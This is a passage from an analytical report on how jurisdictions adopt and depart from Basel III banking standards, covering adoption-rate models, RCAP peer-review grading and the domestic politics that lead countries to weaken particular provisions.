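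The table below gives the position in November 2020 for five rules that were already overdue or complete.

| Rule | Deadline | Years since deadline | In force, EU countries counted singly | In force, EU counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | January 2015 | 5.8 | 27 of 27 | 19 of 19 |
| Revised disclosure rules | December 2016 | 3.9 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Measuring exposure on derivatives | January 2017 | 3.8 | 11 of 27 (41%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
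| Funding ratio | January 2018 | 2.8 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Large-exposure limits | January 2019 | 1.8 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |

About 2.75 years after the deadline, the share of members with a rule was 100% for liquidity coverage, around 80% for the revised credit-risk rule, 63% for the funding ratio and nearly 40% for market risk. The liquidity coverage figure is for final rules and the others are for rules in force, but that difference can't explain a gap this wide.

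Members probably adopted the liquidity coverage rule quickly in part because the Committee let them phase it in. Banks had to meet only 60% of the requirement in 2015, and the level rose by ten percentage points a year until 2019. A government could therefore adopt the rule on time without immediately imposing the full cost on its banks. Fresher memories of the 2008 crisis may also have helped. But a long phase-in does not guarantee timely adoption. The output floor has one too, and several places still have not adopted it.

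For a standard with an agreed deadline and a committee that monitors adoption, a reasonable starting estimate is that 40% to 80% of jurisdictions will have the rule in force three years after the deadline. The best starting point within that range depends on the rule. The slowest rules above mostly concern trading and derivatives, where banks from different countries compete directly for business.

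### A constant-rate model

To get from a share at one date to a share at another, a forecaster needs a model of how adoption proceeds. The simplest treats it like radioactive decay. Every jurisdiction that has not yet adopted has the same chance of doing so in any short period, however long it has already waited and whatever the others do. If r is the rate per year and t is the number of years since the deadline, the share that has still not adopted is exp(−rt), and therefore:

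share adopted = 1 − exp(−rt)

One observation is enough to fit the model. For the market-risk rule in September 2025, t = 2.75, and "nearly 40%" is treated as 40%. Then exp(−2.75r) = 0.6, so r = −ln(0.6) ÷ 2.75, or about 0.186 per year. At that rate, about 17% of the remaining jurisdictions should adopt each year, and half of all jurisdictions should have adopted after ln(2) ÷ 0.186, or about 3.7 years.

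For September 2026 (t = 3.75), the model predicts 1 − exp(−0.186 × 3.75), or 50%. The actual figure was just over 40%. The same calculation also gives overestimates for the other rules.

| Rule | Fitted rate per year | Predicted, September 2026 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk, output floor | 0.59 | 89% | around 85% |
| CVA | 0.44 | 81% | nearly 70% |
| Market risk | 0.19 | 50% | just over 40% |

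A miss of nearly ten points amounts to only about one country, because there are so few members. If 7 of 19 had adopted the market-risk rule by 2025, the model predicts that fewer than two of the other twelve would follow within a year, and one did. Even if the model is exactly right, the chance of one or none is about 43%. The CVA result is harder to attribute to chance. With 13 of 19 having already adopted that rule, the model predicts two more adoptions. Apparently there were none, which would happen about 8% of the time if the model were right.

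For the year before, the model errs in the opposite direction. Run backwards from 80% in September 2025, it implies that 64% of members already had the credit-risk rule in September 2024 and that another 16% adopted it over the following year. But the Basel Committee (2025) announced that the final standards took effect in more than 40% of members during those twelve months. Much of this jump came from a single event, when most of the EU's version began to apply on 1 January 2025. More than 40% of 27 members means at least eleven. If eight of them were EU countries, which share one rulebook, as few as four rulebooks changed, or about a fifth of the total. That is somewhat more than the model's 16%, but far less than 40%.

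Adoptions also cluster before deadlines. Only two Basel Committee members had adopted the revised standard weights for credit risk by September 2021. Six more did over the next year, as the start date approached, according to the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2022). Risk.net's *Basel members speed up implementation of banking reforms* describes a similar rush over six months for an earlier set of capital and liquidity rules.

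A constant adoption rate can't produce these bursts and lulls, because it would require countries to decide independently. But countries share laws, as in the EU, and deadlines. The clearest evidence that they also wait for one another comes from the three jurisdictions with the largest trading banks outside Asia.

### Waiting for the United States

The American agencies issued their first proposal for final Basel III in July 2023, nearly seven months after the deadline. The rules would have taken effect on 1 July 2025, two and a half years late even without further delays. The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise the affected banks' requirements for common equity, the best-quality capital, by 16% overall. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version that would have raised the requirements by 9% for the largest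 banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives both figures. The agencies never formally issued the softer version.

The European Union had moved earlier but also planned to be late. The Commission's October 2021 proposal set a start date of 1 January 2025, two years after the Committee's, on the grounds that banks and supervisors needed more time after the pandemic. Most of the package started on that day, but the Commission postponed the market-risk rule twice, using the full two years the law allowed. In July 2024, about five weeks after the law appeared in the Official Journal, it postponed the rule to 1 January 2026, and in June 2025 it postponed it again, to 1 January 2027. Both times it argued that European banks would be at a disadvantage if they applied the rule while competitors elsewhere, above all in the United States,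 did not.

The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also first set a start date of 1 January 2025. It moved this to July 2025, then to January 2026, and in January 2025 to 1 January 2027. It said it made the last change because it wanted more clarity about American plans, and it also cited the competitiveness of British banks. Unlike the EU, it delayed the whole package. It later proposed giving banks that use their own models for market risk until 2028 to apply that part.

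In February 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told senators that the three agencies had reached a consensus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bowman Says US Regulators Reached Consensus on Basel Plan* (2026). On 19 March the agencies put forward the plan Europe was waiting for, in three proposals described in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026). One would apply the last parts of Basel III to the largest banks, another would revise the standard weights for most other banks, and the third would change the extra capital requirement for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system.

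The American text had become much weaker over time. Bowman said the Basel and surcharge proposals together would cut large banks' requirements "by a small amount" (Roland 2026, *US Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital*). *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, puts the cut at about 5%. The agencies estimate that Tier 1 requirements would fall by 4.3% for the banking subsidiaries of large regional groups and by 7.1% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter. The proposals would also raise the trading threshold for the market-risk rule from $1 billion to $5 billion.

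These percentages cover different groups of banks and different kinds of capital, so they can't be subtracted from one another. But the change of direction is clear: the first draft would have required substantially more capital, and the current one would require slightly less. That alone doesn't make the American rule weaker than the Basel standard, since the first draft went beyond the standard in places. It does suggest that delay may change a rule's content as well as its date, since opponents in the United States used the extra three years to get a different text.

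Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 to expect a final vote that month, and noted that more than a decade had passed since countries agreed on the core standards. Gayed reports that the Federal Reserve's board has scheduled its vote for 10 December. The United States had no final rule as of 6 December, and the vote alone won't complete it because the other two agencies must also adopt the text. Banks would then have a five-year transition. If this began in 2027, it would end around 2032, whereas the Committee's own phase-in of the output floor ends on 1 January 2028.

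| Jurisdiction and rules | First planned start | Planned or actual start | Lag behind 1 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most of the package | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 | 2 years |
| EU, market risk | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4 years, if the date holds |
| United Kingdom, most of the package | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4 years, if the date holds |
| United States | 1 July 2025 | no final rule | almost 4 years and still growing |

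Regulators do not always give their real reasons for a delay. European banks were already lobbying for one, and uncertainty about American plans gave officials a respectable argument for granting it. Still, the EU's choice of what to postpone supports the official explanation. It went ahead with the credit-risk rule and the output floor, which affect a great deal of domestic lending, and delayed only the rule for trading, where its banks compete most directly with American ones.

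In 2020 the Committee warned that late implementation puts "unnecessary pressure" on jurisdictions that keep to the agreed dates. In September 2025, Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), a summary of a discussion among officials and bankers, treated uneven timing as a threat to the level playing field. A jurisdiction without final rules when its review falls due can receive the lowest grade by default, but the largest jurisdictions still waited.

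### What waiting does to a forecast

Suppose ten countries have yet to adopt a rule, and each has a 17% chance of doing so within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that none adopts is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. Now suppose nine are waiting for the tenth and will follow it at once. The chance that none adopts rises to 83%, and the chance that all ten do rises to 17%. The expected number of new adopters is 1.7 in both cases. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence can therefore get the expected number right and still be badly overconfident about the actual number.

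Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability for the leading country first, then estimate the other countries' probabilities conditional on it. For final Basel III, a forecaster in early 2025 would have done better to ask when the United States would publish a credible plan than to extrapolate from the number of members that had already adopted.

The market-risk rule will soon be a much harder test of the constant-rate model. Nearly all members have announced that banks must apply the final standards by April 2027, and the Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete in the first half of that year. At the fitted rate, the share with the market-risk rule in force would rise only from about 42% to 47% by April. The announced dates are probably the better guide, because they are specific and most are already in published rules. But the EU's market-risk date was also in a published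 law when the Commission moved it, so some of the announced dates may well slip.

### Deadlines that move, and lags that have not ended

The lags for final Basel III are measured from the revised deadline. The Committee's governing body moved the deadline back by a year in March 2020 so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic. The Committee had published a first version of the market-risk rule in January 2016 with a start date in 2019. It moved that date to 2022 while it revised the text, and then moved it again with the rest of the package.

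It took 7.75 years from the original 2019 deadline, or 3.75 years from the revised deadline, for about 42% of members to apply a revised market-risk rule. Using the original deadline lowers the fitted adoption rate from about 0.15 per year to 0.07. The revised deadline is fairer for judging whether a country kept its promise, because the members agreed to the change together. The original deadline is better for predicting how long a newly announced standard will take to reach companies, because a new standard may be postponed too. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. A forecaster should record both dates.

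The calculation also needs to include countries that have not adopted yet. Statisticians call their lags censored, meaning that only a minimum length is known so far. In the table above, the only completed lag is the EU's two years for most of the package. An average of completed lags would therefore be two years, although the British and American lags are already close to four. Leaving out the unfinished lags makes adoption look fastest when the slowest countries have not adopted at all. The constant-rate model avoids this error because it uses the share of all jurisdictions, including those still waiting, that have adopted. For individual countries, the simplest solution is to record "at least 3.9 years" and update the entry when the rule takes effect.

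## Measuring how far national rules depart from the standard

Adoption dates don't show whether a country has left out the provisions its banks dislike. In the RCAP peer reviews, officials from other members look for such gaps, judge how much each one matters and assign an overall grade. These grades are the best available measure of divergence in banking. But one bad provision can produce the same grade as several mediocre ones, so a forecaster needs to know how the assessors decide on the grade.

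### How a review runs

The Basel Committee's 2025 Handbook sets out the current procedure, which starts with a self-assessment. Twelve to fourteen months before the report is due, the Committee's secretariat sends the country a table, which the country's officials fill in by comparing their rules with the standard. They return it six to eight months before publication.

Meanwhile, the Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, and the secretariat recruits assessors from other members' central banks and supervisory agencies. The assessors must be independent of the country under review. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has six assessors. A team of four usually reviews the leverage ratio rules of several countries at once.

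The team leader and the country then agree on a scoping note, which sets out the standards to review, the timetable and a sample of banks. The sample should normally cover at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard. The assessors use data from these banks to estimate how much each deviation matters, so the choice of banks can influence the grade. If a lenient rule mainly benefits banks outside the sample, its effect will look smaller than it is. The secretariat can recommend changes to the sample to avoid this bias.

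Two assessors cover each part of the standard. The first goes through it line by line and flags everything in the domestic rule that isn't clearly compliant. The second removes wording differences that have no practical effect, which would probably include "90 days" in the standard becoming "three months" in the domestic rule. The assessors don't grade choices that the Basel text leaves to each country.

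The team sends the remaining list to the country's officials and asks for explanations and data. It may also meet local banks without their regulators present. It then writes a draft report with preliminary grades, and the country comments on it. The cut-off date for final rules comes next, and the team ignores later changes, even those already planned. A country can request a delay to finish an important amendment, but the delay is usually three months at most.

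A separate review team of three or four people checks whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations and consistent with earlier reviews. The full Committee then meets to approve the report by consensus, and a footnote records any remaining minority view. The country under review can comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report with the country's response.

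In the review of South Korea's rules on large exposures, for example, the self-assessment ran from October 2023 to March 2024, according to the Basel Committee. The assessment then lasted until September, the final review took place in October, and the report came out in December 2024.

This procedure gives the country several chances to argue its case, and its officials know their own rules better than the assessors do. Under the Handbook, the report must remain the assessors' expert opinion and not be negotiated. Assessors may find it hard to avoid negotiating in practice, because their own countries will be assessed later. The separate review team is the main protection against leniency, though its members are also officials from the Committee and its member institutions.

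### Deciding which deviations matter

The assessors judge how material a deviation is by its effect on financial stability and on fair competition between banks from different countries. They first sort deviations into those whose effect they can calculate and those that require expert judgement.

A quantifiable deviation changes a number that banks report. The bank from the first section has $54 million of capital and $600 million of risk-weighted assets under the fixed weights. If its country weighted mortgages at 40% instead of the standard's 50%, the bank's risk-weighted assets would fall to $560 million and its capital ratio would rise from 9% to about 9.6%, although neither its loans nor its capital had changed. The assessors would estimate this difference for the banks in the sample. If the banks can't supply the data, the assessors use a proxy, such as the total lending the rule affects.

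The output floor makes the calculation harder, because deviations that have no effect separately can have one together. Suppose the bank uses its own model, which gives risk-weighted assets of $410 million. Besides the lenient mortgage weight, its country gives company loans a weight of 90% instead of the standard's 100%. The bank must use the higher of the model's figure and the floor.

| Domestic rule | Total under fixed weights ($m) | Floor at 72.5% ($m) | Figure the bank must use ($m) |
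|---|---|---|---|
| Both deviations in place | 520 | 377 | 410 |
| Only the mortgage weight corrected | 560 | 406 | 410 |
| Only the company-loan weight corrected | 560 | 406 | 410 |
| Both corrected | 600 | 435 | 435 |

Correcting either weight alone leaves the bank's risk-weighted assets unchanged, but correcting both raises them by $25 million, or 6%. An assessor who measured the two deviations separately and added the results would find no effect. For the overall grade, the team therefore recalculates the total with all the deviations removed at once.

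Some deviations can't be quantified, such as weak rules on who must approve a bank's internal model or what a bank must disclose. For these, the assessors consider how many banks the deviation affects, how much of their business it touches, and whether the country omitted all or only part of the provision. AI safety rules have no equivalent of the capital ratio, so most deviations from a shared AI standard would probably be unquantifiable too.

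The assessors also consider what could happen over the next three years. A lenient rule on a type of derivative that local banks barely trade has little effect today but could have a large one if the business grows. When a deviation could plausibly become material, they are supposed to take a conservative view.

### From deviations to a grade

The four grades reflect the combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition.

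| Grade | Effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or very unlikely |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The definitions contain no numerical thresholds, so two competent teams could agree that a deviation adds 0.6 percentage points to banks' reported ratios and still disagree about whether to grade it limited or significant. Comparison with earlier reviews should narrow the disagreement, but a difference of one grade between two countries is fairly weak evidence that their rules differ much.

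Each review divides the standard into components and grades them separately. The revised rules on risk-weighted assets have eight components, such as the output floor and the fixed weights for credit risk. To grade a component, the team first sets a preliminary grade by adding up the effects of the deviations it can quantify. It then considers the deviations it cannot quantify, which can lower the grade but never raise it.

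The team arrives at the overall grade in the same way, but this grade should also be at most one notch above the worst component grade. The Handbook calls this a "soft expectation", so the team can depart from it with an explanation. A country whose worst component is largely compliant could in principle get a compliant grade overall, but not if its small deviations add up to a noticeable effect.

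The Basel Committee's reviews of the European Union and the United States, published together in December 2014, show how much the worst component matters. The EU's component grades come from the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), and the American ones from its parallel report on the United States. To compare them, the table also averages the component grades, counting compliant as three points, largely compliant as two, materially non-compliant as one and non-compliant as zero. The Committee doesn't calculate this average.

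| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Total components | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 3 | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Ceiling under the one-notch guidance | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The averages are almost identical, and a slightly larger share of the EU's components was fully compliant, but the EU's overall grade was one notch lower. Its one non-compliant component, which exempted certain derivatives, capped the overall grade at materially non-compliant. If the EU had narrowed the exemption enough to raise that component by one notch, the cap would have risen to largely compliant, even with the other thirteen grades unchanged. The assessors could still have chosen the lower grade if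 they thought the remaining deviations were significant taken together.

The EU adopted most of the standard faithfully, but a forecaster who expected this could still have got its overall grade wrong. Looking for the provision a country is most likely to weaken is more useful for predicting its overall grade than estimating its general willingness to comply. For measuring divergence after the fact, the component grades are much more informative than the overall one.

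### The default grade for late rules

Peer reviewers can't compare a rule with the standard until the rule exists. But under the 2025 Handbook, the Committee now grades a country as non-compliant if it misses the deadline for publishing final rules on every component that applies to it. The deadline was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and is 1 January 2028 for risk-weighted assets.

A country that has published seven of the eight components on risk-weighted assets gets the same default grade of "non-compliant" as one that has published none. Once the country publishes the missing rules, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until a team completes the review.

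At the end of September 2026, members without a full set of final rules had fifteen months left to avoid the default grade. The United States can do so comfortably if its agencies finish on the schedule Bowman gave Congress. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that the American proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. This makes planning harder for banks, but it wouldn't trigger the default grade, which depends on when the country publishes its rules.

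A late start can still count against a country in the review. Assessors treat a transition period as a deviation if the standard doesn't provide for it or sets a shorter one, and they measure its effect as of a fixed date, when the standard's own phase-in of the output floor ends. If American banks begin their five-year transition in 2027, they will still have about four years to go on that date.

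Canada could face the same problem for a different reason. It adopted the output floor early, but in February 2025 its bank supervisor, OSFI, indefinitely postponed further increases in the floor. OSFI's *Benchmarking Canadian Bank Capital Ratios to International Peers* (2026) attributes the decision to uncertainty about when other countries would implement Basel III in full. If the Canadian floor is still below 72.5% in January 2028, the assessors will have to decide how much the gap matters.

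The default grade removes one advantage of delay, since a country can no longer avoid a bad grade by having nothing to review. But it may also encourage governments to rush out weak rules. The Basel Committee doesn't plan to publish its reviews of risk-weighted assets in Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye until the second quarter of 2030. If one of these countries published diluted rules in December 2027, it would escape the default grade, and its peers might not grade the rules themselves for more than two years.

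A dataset should group default grades with adoption lags, because a default grade shows that a country is late but not how faithful its eventual rules will be. Counting it as severe divergence would mix up delay and divergence, which a forecaster needs to separate.

### The latest grades

On 3 December 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) graded the United Kingdom largely compliant on both the funding ratio and the limits on large exposures. These were the last reviews in a round that began in 2018. A year earlier, the Committee had found South Korea compliant on the funding ratio but only largely compliant on large exposures, so the same authorities can copy one standard faithfully and weaken another.

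The next round began in late 2025 with the leverage ratio, the capital minimum that ignores risk weights. The first group included Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the Committee published its reports in October 2026. According to HuffPost Korea (2026), South Korea received the top grade overall and for its definitions, exposure measurement and disclosure rules. Korea did better than Britain and Canada, according to the headline, so neither can have been graded higher than largely compliant.

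Korea's supervisor had amended its detailed regulations during the review to address points that needed improvement. Korea's top grade therefore describes the corrected rules, and its original rules may have deserved a lower one. Grades throughout the record have the same limitation. The reviews of the liquidity coverage ratio found more than 200 deviations, according to the Basel Committee's *Review of all members' implementation of the LCR* (2017), yet all four countries in the final batch were graded compliant. Final grades are the right data for estimating how far rules diverge after a peer review. The lists of corrections in the reports' annexes are better for forecasting what countries do when nobody checks.

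The most important grades for final Basel III are not due for some time. The Committee scheduled its first report on risk-weighted assets, which covers Hong Kong, for the last quarter of 2026. Reports on Japan, South Korea and Singapore follow a year later. Those on the EU, Switzerland and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the standard's start date.

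| Jurisdiction | Leverage ratio report | Risk-weighted assets report |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Japan | October 2026 | Q4 2027 |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | October 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| European Union, United States | Q2 2027 | Q2 2029 |
| China | Q2 2027 | Q4 2029 |
| India | Q4 2027 | Q4 2029 |

Anyone who needs an estimate of American divergence before 2029 will have to make it themselves. They can use the Handbook's method, since the Basel text is public and the final American rule will be too. An outsider can compare the two line by line and roughly estimate materiality from banks' published accounts. They would lack confidential bank data and the country's explanations, so their estimate should have a wider range than one from an official review.

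### Should strict rules offset weak ones?

A stricter domestic rule doesn't count as a deviation, but it earns no credit, and assessors may not use it to offset a weaker rule elsewhere. American banks object to this. Carney (2025), in *ABA Viewpoint*, the American Bankers Association's commentary series, argues that the reviews penalise the United States for technical differences without accounting for how much capital its banks must hold overall.

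Carney's main example is securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and investors buy slices that carry different amounts of risk. The Basel method relied partly on credit ratings. American law forbids regulators to rely on them, so the agencies wrote a formula instead, and by their own analysis it produced higher capital requirements on average. The 2014 review still found fault with it. Carney also points to American requirements with no equivalent abroad, including demanding stress tests and a floor set at 100% of the standardised calculation, compared with 72.5% in the Basel text. In Carney's view, capital above the international minimum should count towards compliance.

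The argument about the floor has merit. If the bank in the earlier example had a floor of 100%, it would have to use risk-weighted assets of $600 million whether its own model produced $410 million or $320 million, so a weak rule on internal models would not change its capital requirement. The Handbook measures materiality by the effect on banks' reported ratios, which here would be zero, but it also forbids assessors to offset a deviation with a stricter rule. It isn't obvious which principle should take precedence.

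The securitisation example is less persuasive. A formula that gives a higher requirement on average can still give a lower one for particular slices, and banks would have a reason to buy those slices. A bank can exploit a weak provision even if its country is strict about something else, and its foreign competitors in that line of business are still at a disadvantage.

Offsetting is also difficult in practice. To decide whether strict stress tests make up for a lenient rule on derivatives, assessors would need to convert both into a common unit. Capital is the obvious choice, but the tests and the rule guard against different losses, and the answer would change with each year's stress scenario. Most of the Committee's members have some requirements above the minimum, so many of them could ask for a lenient rule elsewhere to be excused. The reviews would then turn into negotiations over how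 much each strict requirement should offset a lenient one.

A government can also withdraw a strict rule without consulting anyone, because no international agreement requires the rule. Carney calls for the United States to roll back its extra requirements and says that reforming the reviews would then matter much less. The agencies have already relaxed one requirement on Carney's list, a higher leverage ratio for the largest American banks, in a rule that took effect in April 2026. If assessors had accepted that requirement as compensation for a weak provision, the weak provision would have remained after much of the compensation was gone.

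The Handbook published six months after Carney's article partly addresses the complaint. Assessors must concentrate on substance over form, and the review team must give an opinion on whether they have. But the ban on offsetting remains. That seems right for a programme that checks whether countries keep to agreed minimums, although it makes the grades a poor guide to which country's banks are safest. A forecaster can record the deviations as the Committee does and put overall strictness in a separate column, which will be useful for estimating arbitrage because a bank considering moving business abroad will compare total requirements.

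### Supervision and bank behaviour

A grade covers the text of a country's rules. According to the Committee's 2014 press release on the EU, the assessments don't consider how supervisors do their jobs or judge whether banks have enough capital. A country could therefore copy the standard perfectly, employ too few supervisors to enforce it and still receive the top grade. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision in a separate programme, which uses different criteria and doesn't affect the RCAP grade.

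Even well-supervised banks can apply the same rules differently. An older Basel Committee study of 32 large banks, which the Khaleej Times reported, found that some held as much as 20% more capital than others against their investments because they calculated the risks differently. A comparison of national rules would miss much of this variation because it comes from the banks' own models.

The Basel Committee meant studies of this kind to be the third level of the programme, but it has put them on hold until its members have fully implemented the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. Until the studies resume, nobody can tell from the grades whether the new limits on models have narrowed the differences between banks.

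## Finding the provisions a country will resist

A country that weakens a Basel standard usually leaves most of it intact. In the 2014 review, the EU had copied eight of the fourteen parts of the Basel capital rules faithfully but got the lowest possible grade on one. An average adoption delay or an overall grade doesn't show this pattern. To predict which provisions a country will weaken, a forecaster has to ask who in that country would lose from each one, and whether those people had any influence when regulators wrote the standard.

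### Negotiated abroad, contested at home

Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, asks why the United States and the European Union each failed to carry out a Basel accord that they had done much to shape. Her answer is that the people who take part in shaping an accord are different from those who take part in carrying it out.

In the first stage, regulators negotiate the standard in Basel. Politicians mostly stay out of the talks because the subject is technical and no parliament has to ratify the result. The lobbyists who follow the talks work mainly for large international banks, which have the money, expertise and contacts. In the second stage, each government writes its own rule, and it becomes clear who will bear the cost. Small banks that had little influence in Basel have good access to the politicians who represent their towns,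 and they can recruit their borrowers as allies. Together they press for delay or changes to the text.

The clauses most at risk are therefore those that hurt a group with little influence in Basel but a lot at home. Quaglia examines this for both accords in both jurisdictions, using hearings, consultation responses and interviews.

### Basel II in the United States

American regulators were the main promoters of Basel II. From 1998 the Federal Reserve argued that Basel I no longer captured what the biggest banks were doing. Those banks wanted to use their own risk models, and the Basel Committee lacked the expertise to design a system based on those models without the banks' help. Congress held its first hearing in February 2003, more than three years after negotiations began. A trade association of small banks had complained in 2001 that the accord would benefit only the most complex international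 banks, but the complaint did not change the text.

The American agencies then decided to apply Basel II to only about a dozen banks, which held roughly two thirds of the country's bank assets. About 7,000 others would stay on Basel I. In 2005 the agencies estimated that Basel II would lower capital requirements by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of the large banks. A small bank could have needed more capital than a much larger competitor for a loan to the same company.

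Small banks took this complaint to Congress. Many congressional districts have several small banks, while the big banks cluster in a few states. Members of both parties proposed a bill to set a common American position in Basel and require a review of the accord, but it never passed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has to deal with banks that fail, objected because it thought such a large cut in capital was dangerous.

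The agencies delayed their formal proposal until September 2006 and added limits on how far the big banks' capital could fall. In December they offered small banks a revised version of Basel I with lower requirements. They issued the final rule for the big banks a year later, after the Committee's deadline. In practice, the United States had not implemented Basel II when the financial crisis began.

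This was much more a case of lag than of divergence. The agencies kept the leverage ratio and added a temporary floor based on Basel I, which made the American rule stricter than the accord. Citigroup, JPMorgan and two other large banks complained that the proposal would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to small banks' lobbying and how much to worries about safety, since both contributed to it. Quaglia thinks the safety argument lent legitimacy to the small banks' campaign. Officials at the deposit insurer might well have said that the campaign lent support to the safety argument.

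### Why the positions reversed

The EU passed Basel II into law in June 2006 with little resistance, and no large group of domestic banks stood to lose much. The law applied the accord to every bank, but many small banks could use a simple version of the models approach, and the Commission expected capital requirements to fall by only about 5% on average.

With Basel III, by contrast, the Committee refused three requests from continental European banks. Savings and cooperative banks, especially important in Germany, have few ways to raise ordinary share capital and wanted instruments that mix debt and equity to count in its place. French groups that own insurers wanted to count the same capital in both the bank and the insurer. Continental banks also wanted lower risk weights for loans to small and medium-sized firms. After the Committee refused, the banks formed alliances at home with employers'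 federations and small-business associations, and the EU law of 2013 granted at least part of each request. Britain's Treasury minister, whose government wanted tougher rules, complained during negotiations over the law that "We are not implementing the Basel agreement".

American small banks campaigned just as hard against Basel III. The agencies received more than 2,000 comments, a petition with more than 14,000 signatures and a letter from more than fifty senators. The agencies gave small banks relief in three areas, including home mortgages, and the United States still received the second-highest grade.

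| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Large cut in requirements for a dozen banks, none for 7,000 others; late and modified | Small banks objected and got relief; largely compliant |
| European Union | Modest effects, spread fairly evenly; adopted in 2006 | Costs for savings banks, cooperative banks and their borrowers; materially non-compliant |

Quaglia attributes the difference to who bore the costs. The scope of the domestic law seems to matter as well. Basel standards cover only internationally active banks, so the American agencies could make concessions to a small-town bank without departing from the standard. The EU applies one set of rules to all its banks, so a concession to a Bavarian savings bank usually applies to Deutsche Bank too. Similar political pressure can therefore lead to very different compliance grades.

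In both jurisdictions the resistance came from governing and opposition parties alike, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that an election will end this kind of resistance.

### The exceptions of 2013

Two Basel Committee reviews of the EU's rules come close to a before-and-after test of Quaglia's second stage. The Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2012) reviewed a draft of the EU law that member governments had agreed on in May 2012, and found twelve of the fourteen parts compliant or largely compliant. The two failures were the definition of capital and the rules on internal models for credit risk. The rules on derivatives counterparties passed, but in the final review, summarised in the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014), they received the lowest grade of any part.

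The law had changed. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), an analysis by a Brussels think tank, explains that legislators added the derivatives exemption and the relief for small-firm loans late in the process. The grade for the definition of capital rose to "largely compliant". Bruegel suspects that European negotiators persuaded the reviewers that the European definition had a smaller effect than they had first thought.

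The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) picks out three departures that weighed on the EU's grade and defends each one. It also argues more generally that the EU needs some flexibility because it applies rules designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. Bruegel answers that the EU could have avoided a breach by confining the exceptions to small and medium-sized banks. That seems right, because the diversity of European banking explains why legislators wanted exceptions but not why the largest banks needed them too.

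**Loans to small firms.** EU law lets banks multiply the risk-weighted amount of these loans by a "supporting factor" below one, which reduces the capital the banks need. Small firms got cheaper credit, or at least avoided more expensive credit. The Commission said that legislators introduced the factor to protect growth and jobs by cancelling the increase in capital requirements that Basel III would have caused.

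The number they chose does this exactly. Basel III added a buffer of 2.5% to the 8% minimum, for a total of 10.5%, and 8 ÷ 10.5 is 0.7619. The 2013 law applied this factor to firms that owed a bank up to €1.5 million. The EU later extended it, and *Transitional provisions, reports, reviews and amendments*, part of Britain's retained copy of the EU regulation, gives the longer formula. If E is the total the firm owes, in millions of euros:

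factor = [0.7619 × min(E, 2.5) + 0.85 × max(E − 2.5, 0)] ÷ E

For a firm that owes €5 million, the factor is (1.905 + 2.125) ÷ 5, or about 0.81. If the normal weight is 100%, the bank needs about €322,000 of capital instead of €400,000 at the 8% minimum.

The exception survives and has grown. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), which brought final Basel III into EU law, still refers to the adjustment as one banks may be using. The Committee has also moved some way towards Europe by cutting the standard weight for many loans to small and medium-sized companies from 100% to 85% in final Basel III.

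**Government debt.** A bank allowed to use its own models was supposed to extend them over time to nearly all its holdings. EU law let such banks keep government bonds under the fixed weights permanently, and the fixed weight for EU governments' bonds was often zero. If a bank's model would have given €10 billion of bonds a weight of 10%, the bank would have needed €80 million of capital at the 8% minimum, but with a fixed weight of zero it needed none.

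Governments gained because banks had more reason to lend to them. Bruegel calls the EU's treatment of public and company borrowers a mild form of financial repression, the economists' term for rules that steer savings towards favoured borrowers. The Commission said in its defence that a remedy was coming. Legislators had already asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, to write guidelines by 2018 limiting the permanent use of fixed weights.

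The standard itself eventually changed. According to the 2024 regulation, final Basel III no longer requires a bank that uses models for one class of loans to use them for all the others. Banks can still keep government bonds under fixed weights, and doing so no longer departs from the standard. The regulation also restored an earlier relief for bonds that one member state issues in another's currency, such as Romanian bonds in euros, citing the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

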